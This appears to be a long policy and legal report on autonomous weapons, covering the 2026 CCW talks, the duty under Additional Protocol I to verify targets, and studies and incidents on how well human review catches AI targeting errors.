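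Such a process could restore the wording lost in September. States that join can choose their own voting rules, so neither the United States nor Russia could remove a requirement for human assessment or predictability. The UN General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, or a group of governments could invite others to a conference. In 2025, Stop Killer Robots urged states to begin "with all those who are willing to do so".

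The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, which illustrates Singapore's objection. The influence that supporters say those treaties have on non-members also has limits. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Governments might be just as reluctant to accept a human check that slowed their weapons if a hostile neighbour had not accepted it.

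States that support a treaty also do not necessarily support leaving the CCW. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. India opposed parallel sets of rules, and South Korea wanted all the major states in one process. Even Norway, which had started the separate talks on cluster munitions, told the preparatory meeting that the CCW was uniquely well suited to autonomous weapons. Not all of the 98 states are therefore likely to join a separate conference.

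### What the Review Conference decided

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama tried to start treaty negotiations based on the September report. They proposed 25 days of meetings in 2027, ending with a draft protocol that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). The negotiators would build on the September elements, but the proposal specified no prohibitions or restrictions and left the protocol's content, including any human check, to the negotiations.

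The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on the subject, then proposed a slower timetable. He suggested 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The total of 30 days would have equalled the time the GGE had just spent producing its report.

The conference ran from 16 to 20 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the mandate in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and drafted a sentence under which the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only where necessary. Løvold reports a rumour among delegates that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. That would explain why the majority's concessions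 on the form of the instrument did not persuade Russia.

In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the parties gave the GGE a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to JURIST, they left open until the end of that work whether the instrument would be binding.

JURIST, Løvold and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) all describe the mandate, but none reports whether the conference also endorsed the September elements. The mandate alone does not show whether it did, because the GGE had recommended endorsement and a decision on future work separately. None mentions an attempt to restore the verification clause either. They describe a dispute over whether to negotiate and what kind of instrument to produce. That fits the majority's plan to recover lost wording later, though someone may have raised the clause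 in the closed meetings.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward" that went as far as consensus allowed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but admitted that people might view it positively or negatively. According to ABC News, Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said states were putting off the problem for two more years. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

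Both sides can find support in the mandate's wording. In 2021, states told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", a mandate Stop Killer Robots complained about at the time. In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and now they want the instrument itself. The task has become more concrete, which supports the chair's view that the September report was a step in a longer process. But the verb is still "elaborate", and five years of work under such mandates produced no treaty.

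The UN General Assembly, where a few objections cannot block a text, also took up autonomous weapons shortly before the conference. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on 29 October in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Stop Killer Robots recorded 156 votes in favour the year before. Voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than joining a treaty would.

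So far, the outcome favours those who warned that the weak text would limit what could be agreed later. The compromise kept the military powers in the talks, and they accepted a mandate to produce some kind of instrument. But Austria, Brazil and the others had accepted the September report as a basis for negotiations, which they did not get. The states that could block the lost wording in September can do so again in 2027 and 2028. Even the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared from the new mandate, although the September report contained both prohibitions and regulations.

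This does not show that refusing the report in September would have worked better. Russia objected in November to negotiating at all, so it would probably have rejected a stronger text too, and the majority would have arrived at the conference without any agreed elements. The result is a stronger argument against relying on the CCW to restore the wording than against accepting the report. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now go elsewhere, but the majority would first have to decide whether a stronger rule is worth having without the United States and Russia.

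## Does the law of war already require targets to be verified?

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I already requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. A non-binding UN report could not have repealed that duty. But the article does not specify whether a machine may do some of the verification, or how long before the strike people may do the rest. Lawyers disagree on both points, so they also disagree about whether the wording removed in September restated existing law or added to it.

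### Who must verify, and how thoroughly

Attackers have to verify that a target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically bear such duties. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the full paper behind Sari's Lieber Institute essay, finds that states now mostly take a broader view. The British manual extends the duty to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative", as long as they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. With an autonomous weapon, the broader view would cover the commander who orders its use and usually the operator who decides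 when and where to activate it.

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The CCW's own protocols on mines and incendiary weapons use this definition. The military considerations include the danger to troops who would have to go and look at the target, and whether another unit needs the only reconnaissance drone.

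The duty therefore concerns effort, not results. One early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had duly identified their targets as military objectives. The United Kingdom objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the negotiators settled on requiring attackers to do everything feasible. A commander who did so and still hit a school has not broken this particular rule.

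States also differ on how sure an attacker must be. The Red Cross, in its commentary on the Protocol, tells planners to seek more information even if they have only slight doubt. The United Kingdom gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain want reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief that does not rest on speculation. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and the danger of misidentification. But an army that programs an autonomous weapon still has to turn one of these standards into a number, the degree of match at which the weapon attacks.

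The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the Protocol, but Sari and the Red Cross's study of customary rules say the same duty binds them as customary law. American and Israeli sources support this. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual tells attackers to review how accurate and reliable their information is and to confirm that the target is the one they intended. The US delegate told the September session that feasibility is central to "the obligation to take precautions in attack", according to the UN transcript. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the army needs thoroughly verified information about a civilian's identity and activities before attacking that person for taking part in hostilities.

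Turkey's view is less clear, because its reservation about settled custom on 4 September concerned the report and did not mention Article 57.

### Four parts of one duty

The article treats verification as a single act. Sari divides it into four:

1. gathering information about the possible target;
2. assessing how reliable that information is;
3. classifying the target in law, which means deciding whether it is a military objective;
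4. confirming that the object about to be struck is the one to which all this applies.

Sari calls the last part "individuation", and his argument depends on it. A lawyer may correctly conclude that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but this does not show that the vehicle a sensor has just detected is one. It might be an ice-cream van, as he points out in his Lieber Institute essay. The duty concerns "the objectives to be attacked", meaning particular things and people rather than categories.

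Courts have read the law in the same way. In the *Strugar* case, which concerned the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the defence suggested that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The Yugoslavia tribunal looked for credible intelligence that supported treating the specific target as military, but found none. In another case, its appeals judges looked at who was targeted in each incident and refused to accept that the kind of zone made the attacks lawful.

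In a planned NATO strike, headquarters staff can do the first three parts days or weeks ahead. They collect intelligence in a target folder, test the sources and check with legal advisers that the target is lawful. Just before the attack, somebody then has to recognise the actual building or vehicle as the one described in the folder. NATO calls this positive identification. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require attackers to keep reassessing the target until they strike, even if it was recently added to an approved list.

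When an operator activates an autonomous weapon, they know the category of target and the area, but they cannot confirm a particular object because the weapon has not found one yet. Sari concludes that the operator cannot complete the duty to verify the target at that point, however careful the preparation. The people who planned the attack still have that duty, but they have to fulfil part of it through the weapon.

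### How two weapons divide the work

The Harpy is an Israeli munition that circles and searches for hostile radars. Before launch, people legally classify active enemy air-defence radars as military objectives, compile a library of their signals and set how closely a detected signal must match it. After launch, the weapon detects a signal, measures the match and confirms the particular radar it will hit.

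Sari considers the machine's share modest for two reasons. The weapon recognises its target by the hostile emission that defines the category, so it needs no further judgement about what the object is. It also attacks as soon as it has a match and does not have to track one object among many.

His other example is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that can learn what a type of target looks like and recognise it with a camera. In normal use the pilot assigns a particular target to each bomb, so the Geneva characterisation would exclude it. But Rafael lets the user decide whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another, and has mentioned a possible upgrade that would select the secondary target automatically. Sari therefore imagines a similar system sent to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows.

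| Part of the duty | Harpy | System modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon detects emissions | People build the target profiles; the weapon searches with a camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required match; the weapon measures it | People set the required match; the weapon measures it |
| Classifying in law | People approve hostile radars as a category | People approve each category of vehicle |
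| Confirming this object | The weapon, from the radar signal | The weapon, from learned visual features |

The second system has a similar-looking division, but it performs more steps that could go wrong. It recognises a self-propelled gun by its outline, so verification is only as good as the outline is at indicating the legally relevant facts. The system also ranks several possible targets, distributes its attacks among them and tracks each chosen vehicle until the strike. If it loses one vehicle and starts tracking another, the earlier confirmation does not apply to the new one.

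People can examine the finished target profile if the system learns only before launch. But a system that adjusts the profile on its own after launch, or changes how closely a target must match it, alters the category that people approved, so their classification no longer covers what it attacks.

### The Red Cross's case for judgement at activation

In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026; December 2025 version), the ICRC argues that the rules on attacks presuppose human judgement about the context. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must determine this when they activate the weapon, before it starts searching.

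The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but finds support in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. Under this reading, the user must ensure that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will be lawful, even if circumstances change in ways a user could reasonably foresee.

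In the ICRC's view, an army that activates a weapon to attack enemy troop carriers is already carrying out an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the same area could foreseeably trigger it. A user can judge such risks for only a limited set of possible strikes, so the ICRC wants tight limits on targets, area and duration.

In one of his three objections, Sari doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones. When a weapon collects sensor data and compares it with a profile to a set level of confidence, it is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and both are parts of the legal duty.

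He also argues that the ICRC overlooks the particular object the weapon selects, which the operator cannot confirm as a lawful target until the weapon has found it. If humans had to make every legal determination before activation, including this one, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it proposes to ban some of these weapons and restrict the others.

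Sari's third objection is that the ICRC contradicts itself. It says that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions, and that attackers must keep gathering and analysing information during an attack as far as feasible. If the attack begins when the weapon is activated, this work must continue while the weapon searches for targets, and Sari says that only the machine can do it.

The ICRC's own paper contains much of a good reply. In it, the ICRC asks humans to judge both whether a target is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. If a commander concludes that anything this sensor will match in this stretch of sea tonight is an enemy warship, the commander has made a legal judgement, and the weapon applies it when it finds a match. Whether the matching is called technical or legal matters less than Sari suggests, because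 both he and the ICRC hold people responsible for relying on it.

The claim that no autonomous weapon could then be lawful is also too strong. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets, which Sari himself describes as a duty of effort. An operator who cannot confirm an object before the weapon finds it can still take feasible steps, such as choosing a place where nothing civilian resembles the target.

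In accusing the ICRC of inconsistency, Sari also leaves out a qualification. The ICRC rejects classifying objects in advance "except to some extent" for those that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and it would limit autonomous weapons to these targets. It also wants designers to let users monitor the weapon and intervene in time, which would let a person, and not only the machine, evaluate new information after launch.

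This reply works well at sea or in an empty desert but poorly in a town, where no one could foresee everything that might match the target profile. The ICRC would have the army use another weapon there, while Sari would ask whether the system is reliable enough for the task. The ICRC also demands that all possible strikes be lawful, which seems stricter than a duty to do everything feasible, even though the ICRC allows for what users can foresee.

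### When existing law requires a person to look

Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that requires humans to do the verification. The treaty specifies who has the duty but not which tools they may use. Other lawyers cite the Protocol's rule that, in case of doubt, attackers must treat a person or an ordinarily civilian object as civilian. The scholar Damian Copeland argues that a word like "doubt" presupposes human thought, so a state may require people to apply the rule or directly control its application. Sari replies that a weapon can comply by not firing whenever its confidence falls below a set level.

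That answer is only partly convincing. A confidence score measures how well an object fits the profile, so a van of the right shape may score highly. A person who sees children queuing beside it has a reason for doubt that the score may not reflect. Sari accepts that somebody must ask whether a reasonable commander would rely on the chosen confidence level, which requires human judgement before launch.

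Sari also accepts that the law sometimes requires people to take part. If people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, "everything feasible" includes having them do it, other things being equal. The exception is when the military disadvantage of involving people would far outweigh any protection it could add, for example because the delay would make the attack pointless. Sari would then allow an army to delegate all four parts to a system that can verify targets to the required standard.

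The ICRC, much like Human Rights Watch, argues that an army's choice of weapon does not excuse failing to take a precaution. If the precaution would have been feasible with another weapon, the rules may require the army to use that weapon.

If a munition with a working video link is circling over a row of parked trucks, an operator could look at them before the strike and would probably recognise a civilian convoy. On either view, the army would need a good reason not to let the operator look. The crew of a ship under missile attack has such a reason. Existing law therefore requires human verification in some attacks but has no general rule that a human must verify every target. The provision as the press described it would have gone further, because it had no exception for cases where a check is not feasible.

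### Three ways to comply after launch

Autonomous weapons leave open the question of proportionality as well as verification. Nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm from an attack against its military advantage without knowing what is near the particular target. Confirming that a signal comes from an enemy radar does not reveal whether a family lives in the house next to it. Sari describes three ways to deal with this problem.

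The weapon could return control to a human and provide the sensor data needed for a decision. In his Lieber Institute essay, he calls this "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack. In the full paper, he describes it as "not impossible" but suboptimal. The paper's view is more convincing, because a half-minute delay may ruin an interception but make no difference to an attack on a parked vehicle.

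Alternatively, the weapon could make the assessment itself. To assess proportionality, it would have to judge how much advantage destroying a radar would bring on that day of the campaign, and whether that advantage justifies the likely deaths. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current systems cannot make such judgements.

The last option is to program the weapon to break off any attack that raises a legal question it cannot handle. It would only have to detect that civilians or civilian property might be at risk, without weighing that risk. This is the least technically demanding of the three options, but it would make the weapon much less useful. Harm to civilian objects also counts under the proportionality rule, so the weapon would have to abandon an attack on a tank next to a parked car, even if a human commander could lawfully have approved it. A weapon that senses only radar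 emissions would need another sensor to detect the car.

The ICRC's limits would avoid some of these choices. If an area contains no civilians or civilian objects, a commander can judge before launch that no civilian harm is expected, whichever tank the weapon finds. But the limits would also rule out autonomous attacks in many of the places where armies now fight.

### What the deletion changes in law

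The deletion removed no legal obligation, because the report was never going to create one. An army that had to verify its targets on 3 September still had to on 5 September. Turkey's reservation before the adoption supports this, although Turkey made it to prevent new obligations. If nothing in the report can change the law, leaving out a passage is unlikely to change it either.

Even the late drafts probably did not word the measures on the human role as obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate listed paragraphs that used "must". Her list included paragraphs 34 and 37 but not 35 and 36, which dealt with control and human judgement, though she said it was incomplete.

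How much was lost depends on what "assessment of legal obligations by a human" meant. If humans must make every legal determination, as the ICRC believes, the phrase restated a duty armies already have, and removing it makes the draft less clear. Sari considered the phrase ambiguous and wanted the group to confirm that it did not prevent delegation to machines, so for him the deletion would remove a likely source of dispute.

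The Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University had suggested tying the text more closely to existing law. According to the United Nations transcript, they wanted it to name "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and require these people to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects. That wording would have made it much harder to argue that the text created a new standard.

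The deletion is a weak basis for reinterpreting Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters take into account later agreements between a treaty's parties about its meaning, and later practice that shows such an agreement. The September report is poor evidence of either because the parties to a different convention adopted it, and some of them have not joined the Protocol.

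Israel, the United States and China also had different reasons for wanting to change the human assessment. China's delegate argued that countries understand legal obligations differently and called those obligations internal affairs. These positions do not establish a shared interpretation of the duty to verify, and delegates finished the text in closed meetings that left no public record of their reasons.

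Rejected wording can matter later, however. Lawyers today cite the rejection of "ensure" in the 1970s to show that the duty in Article 57 concerns effort, not results. The September drafts cannot be used this way to interpret a treaty concluded in 1977, but they could be used to interpret any future instrument on autonomous weapons. If that instrument also lacked a requirement for human assessment, a government could argue that states had considered the requirement and refused it. The "without prejudice" wording in the report's recommendations weakens this argument but does not rule it out.

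Governments' explanations in the public debate are better evidence of customary law than an unexplained deletion, because they show what states believe the law requires. Delegations disagreed about human control, which makes it hard to claim that a new customary rule of human assessment exists. This disagreement does not weaken the duty to verify targets. Australia, Israel and the United States denied that human control is a separate rule, but they did not dispute that duty.

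States that want a human role can also cite an older agreement. In 2019 the group concluded by consensus that distinction, proportionality and precautions must be applied "through a chain of responsible command and control by human beings". The US delegate relied on this conclusion on 1 September when proposing new wording for the chain of command.

The deletion may have more influence on military manuals and procedures. Turkey's delegate called the report a "technical reference", and officers writing rules for a new weapon may well use it as one. A sentence about human assessment would have given them a reason to include that step. Denmark and Norway already require repeated checks in their own manuals, but a country without such rules now has less guidance. If many armies come to rely on machines to confirm targets and other states do not object, lawyers may one day cite that practice to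 show what "everything feasible" requires. The practice would be much stronger legal evidence than the removal of a sentence from a non-binding report.

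## Do human checks prevent mistaken strikes?

People who review a machine's targets catch some of its mistakes, but how many depends heavily on what they can see for themselves. Military cadets in one recent experiment seldom accepted wrong advice, whereas civilians in another changed correct answers because of a robot's random guesses. Nearly all the evidence comes from decision-support systems, where a human formally approves each strike. This evidence therefore applies mainly to the check the press described, in which a person verifies each target, and much less to the legal assessment in the Geneva drafts.

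### Experiments on reviewing a machine's advice

The worst results come from a simulated drone war. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online a series of eight images, each for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, but its opinions were in fact random.

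When the robot gave a different identification, people changed theirs in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Accuracy fell from 72% for first answers to 54% after the two differed in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online. The people who changed their answers had been less sure of them at first. They could not look at the marked image again, so they had to weigh an uncertain memory against the robot's confident answer.

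Experts can also go wrong with the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

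Recent military experiments are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task three years earlier. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%.

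Those percentages apparently include trials in which the AI was right, which makes both groups look more careful than they were. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model, so the cadets still did much better. The cadets also adjusted their trust to what they knew about the adviser, switching almost twice as often when they heard that it had been extensively tested.

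Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. It covers 516 cadet trials, roughly the number expected if every easier round with AI advice were included.

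An Australian experiment found that trainee officers largely ignored image labels when deciding whether to shoot, whether the labels were right or wrong. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 81 trainees play the gunner of a remote weapon and watch video clips of a stranger approaching Australian soldiers. Some clips carried correct labels like those image-recognition software produces, some carried wrong labels and some had none. The labels made no significant difference, even after the researchers blurred the footage to make the trainees less certain.

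The trainees made many errors of their own. The researchers estimate that they made the right decision 94% of the time when a person in uniform held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when the person held an oddly shaped camera, so about two out of three would have shot someone who posed no threat. Both estimates assume that the software's label was wrong, but in the clear footage a correct label did not improve the trainees' accuracy at all. They ignored the software, which protected them from its mistakes but also meant that they got no help from it when it was right.

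The largest study used a replica of a real targeting system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky (2026), a coauthor of the study, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the system. The gap was widest when many civilians were likely to be harmed, and it closed when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

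Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. One is that being willing to approve a strike is different from being able to judge it well. Someone who distrusts the software may reject more targets and still approve the mistaken ones. If more detail makes people trust the software as much as a human analyst, that helps only when the software is reliable enough to justify that trust.

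The results of these experiments are compatible because the participants had different information. In the trials used to calculate their error rates, the cadets could compare every feature of the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. The cadets may also have been unusually alert because the advice they received was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People reviewing a targeting system that is right nine times out of ten might therefore be less watchful than these experiments suggest.

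### Illustration: 1,000 proposed targets

In a hypothetical case, a decision-support system proposes 1,000 targets in a day, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers approve every lawful target, and the army strikes everything they approve.

| | Reviewers catch 20% of errors | Reviewers catch 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected | 20 | 80 |
| Mistaken strikes | 80 | 20 |
| Lawful strikes | 900 | 900 |
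| Mistaken strikes as a share of all strikes | 8.2% | 2.2% |

In both cases an army could truthfully say a human had approved every strike, but 60 more attacks would hit the wrong target under the poor review.

A single reviewer would have about 86 seconds per target when working 24 hours without a break, or 29 seconds in an eight-hour shift. To give each target ten minutes, the army would need 21 people working eight hours each, which is a small staff for a campaign of that size.

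Even good reviewers may not make up for the larger number of targets an AI system proposes. If a slower, human-led process had proposed 100 targets with the same error rate and nobody had checked them, there would have been ten mistaken strikes, half as many as with 1,000 targets and a good review. In Shereshevsky's example, a traditional process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day.

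Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany also argue that this speed is dangerous even when every target is lawful. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the means to find and attack them all. A reviewer who asks only whether a target is lawful will approve every one of these, so verification does not limit this kind of destruction.

### Gaza: a check on the wrong question

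In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, a decision-support system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Their account relied on several Israeli intelligence sources, according to Fortune (2024). Longreads (2024) quotes a passage in which a source says officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. By this account, the checks were this brief even though the army knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases.

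Checking only that the target is male would stop an attack on a woman whom the software had marked by mistake. It could not protect a male civilian, however carefully the officer did it. Limiting the check to the target's sex was as much a problem as spending only 20 seconds on it.

The Israeli military disputes this account. SpaceWar quotes its spokesman as saying that the database was "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and that an intelligence officer and a field commander had to approve every target. The Conversation quotes a further statement that analysts must carry out "independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military also rejects "outright" the claim that its tools serve a policy of mass killing.

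The military was describing its rules and the sources were describing what some officers did, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, consider the reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, a stricter confidence threshold would have been the main safeguard, because reviewers who followed the rules would still have approved many of the doubtful targets.

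The error rate is also uncertain. Lavender marked about 37,000 people, according to *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, which warns that the 90% accuracy figure is an operator's claim that nobody has validated. It is unclear what the 90% is a percentage of. If one in ten people on the list were there by mistake, that would be about 3,700 people. This would not be a count of mistaken strikes, because the army may not have attacked everyone on the list.

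An Israeli intelligence source had earlier said that human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. This is doubtful, because spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 people would take about 770 eight-hour shifts, which 26 analysts could work in a month. Ten minutes may well be too short to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group, but the shortage of time still resulted at least partly from decisions about staffing and pace.

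Reviewers also depend on the quality of the data. Human Rights Watch documented four Israeli digital tools in Gaza that it says rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. An officer who checks a recommendation against the same faulty data will often reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Iran: 1,000 targets and a school

The US air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which helped identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to NV. An opinion article in The Diplomatic Insight, *How 'Epic Fury' Exposed International Humanitarian Law's Fatal Gap*, gives a figure of 5,500 targets over eleven days, an average of 500 a day.

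The campaign also used AI for decision support. Admiral Brad Cooper, who spoke publicly about the campaign's use of AI, wrote on 11 March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes this statement and his remark that AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days. His statement shows that people approved the strikes, but not how long they spent on each one or what they could check.

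Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that a US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. This reduction may also leave fewer people who could notice that something is wrong. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons offers no safeguard because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, it does not cover systems that only recommend targets.

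The best-known suspected mistake of the campaign is the strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them young girls. The Diplomatic Insight puts the death toll above 170 and says the investigative group Bellingcat, *The New York Times* and eight munitions experts attributed the strike to US Tomahawk missiles. It also says nobody had announced an investigation, but the US Defense Department told CNN it was investigating.

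Nobody has shown publicly that an AI system proposed the school as a target. Human Rights Watch says only that "some critics" blamed targeting errors and civilian casualties in the campaign on over-reliance on AI. Some reports suggest that old satellite images led to the strike, because a military facility had once stood near the site. If so, an officer could have studied those images for an hour and still approved the strike. A recent photograph would probably have prevented it, whether or not software had chosen the target.

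### Air defences: one crew doubted, another trusted

Automated air defences detect and classify aircraft, and many can fire without an operator's command. In two of their best-known accidents, however, the crews themselves decided to fire, so these cases are closer to decision support than to autonomous weapons.

In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

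The opposite happened in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. A US Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. Trusting the machine would have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, so no general rule to trust or distrust it would have protected both aircraft. Both crews needed a quick and reliable way to identify the aircraft.

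Operators of newer systems may have even less opportunity to check targets. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites research by Bode and Watts in which controllers of fast AI-enabled weapons felt outpaced and overwhelmed. The paper also warns that a pilot supervising armed drones in combat might overlook a civilian aircraft that the software had wrongly put on a target list.

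There is very little field evidence on weapons that choose their targets on their own. Asia Times described a July attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but people had picked the station as the target, so the attack cannot show whether a reviewer would have prevented the deaths.

### Do machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

People make serious targeting errors without AI. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in and around a white Toyota that US forces believed was carrying a bomb. *Out of three or four in a room* reports that a military investigation suggested they had misinterpreted the intelligence, which included eight hours of drone video. The analysts had far more than 86 seconds, but they seem to have interpreted what they saw to fit what they expected.

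Software does not get tired, frightened or vengeful. According to a reader's summary of *Black Box Warfare* in the comments under Schneier's post, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Optimists therefore hope that AI will prevent some of the mistakes that soldiers make with little time and poor information, as the Australian Army Research Centre explains. Pessimists fear that soldiers will take less care once they can blame a machine. The results from the Australian trainees support neither side, because their decisions barely changed with the labels.

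To show that machines make fewer mistakes, researchers would have to compare people and software on the same targets with the same information, including unfamiliar objects such as the strange camera. None of the experiments here did this. Lavender's supposed 90% accuracy comes with no human figure for comparison, and the comparison between 20 people with Maven and 2,000 without it is more about staffing than errors. Good software may well already be better than a frightened soldier at recognising tanks, but it is much less clear that it can tell whether a man in ordinary clothes is a fighter.

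Even if machines make fewer mistakes than people, that would not justify removing the human check, because a reviewer who can only refuse a strike cannot turn a civilian into a target. If the software is wrong about 2% of targets and a tired reviewer catches a quarter of those errors, the review prevents some mistaken strikes even though the reviewer is worse than the software at identifying targets overall. The *Vincennes* crew, by contrast, could attack an aircraft that the machine had identified as civilian.

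Human checks also have drawbacks. If the reviewers in the illustration also rejected 10% of the 900 lawful targets, the army would lose the chance to strike 90 of them, and commanders might press the reviewers to be less strict. In missile defence, people the system is protecting can die if a reviewer wrongly refuses a target. Checks can also make analysts careless, because they expect someone else to find their mistakes. These drawbacks are a reason to choose carefully where to require a check.

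### When a check is more than a formality

More time probably helps reviewers, but the experimental evidence is weak. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people compared photographs of faces with the help of a recognition system. When the system made an error, their accuracy fell by 44% under high time pressure, 45% under medium pressure and 31% under low pressure. The difference between conditions was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each. Most participants failed to correct the system even when they had more time.

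The time a reviewer needs depends on what they are checking. Eighty-six seconds may be enough to compare a tank with a photograph taken that morning, but not to work out whether someone belongs to an armed group.

Reviewers also need information that could reveal the mistake. A second sensor, a recent image or a report from someone nearby can contradict the software, whereas a confidence score mostly repeats its conclusion. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment in which people chose between two plans with automated advice. An explanation of the advice helped them use it more accurately, but information about the system's confidence did not.

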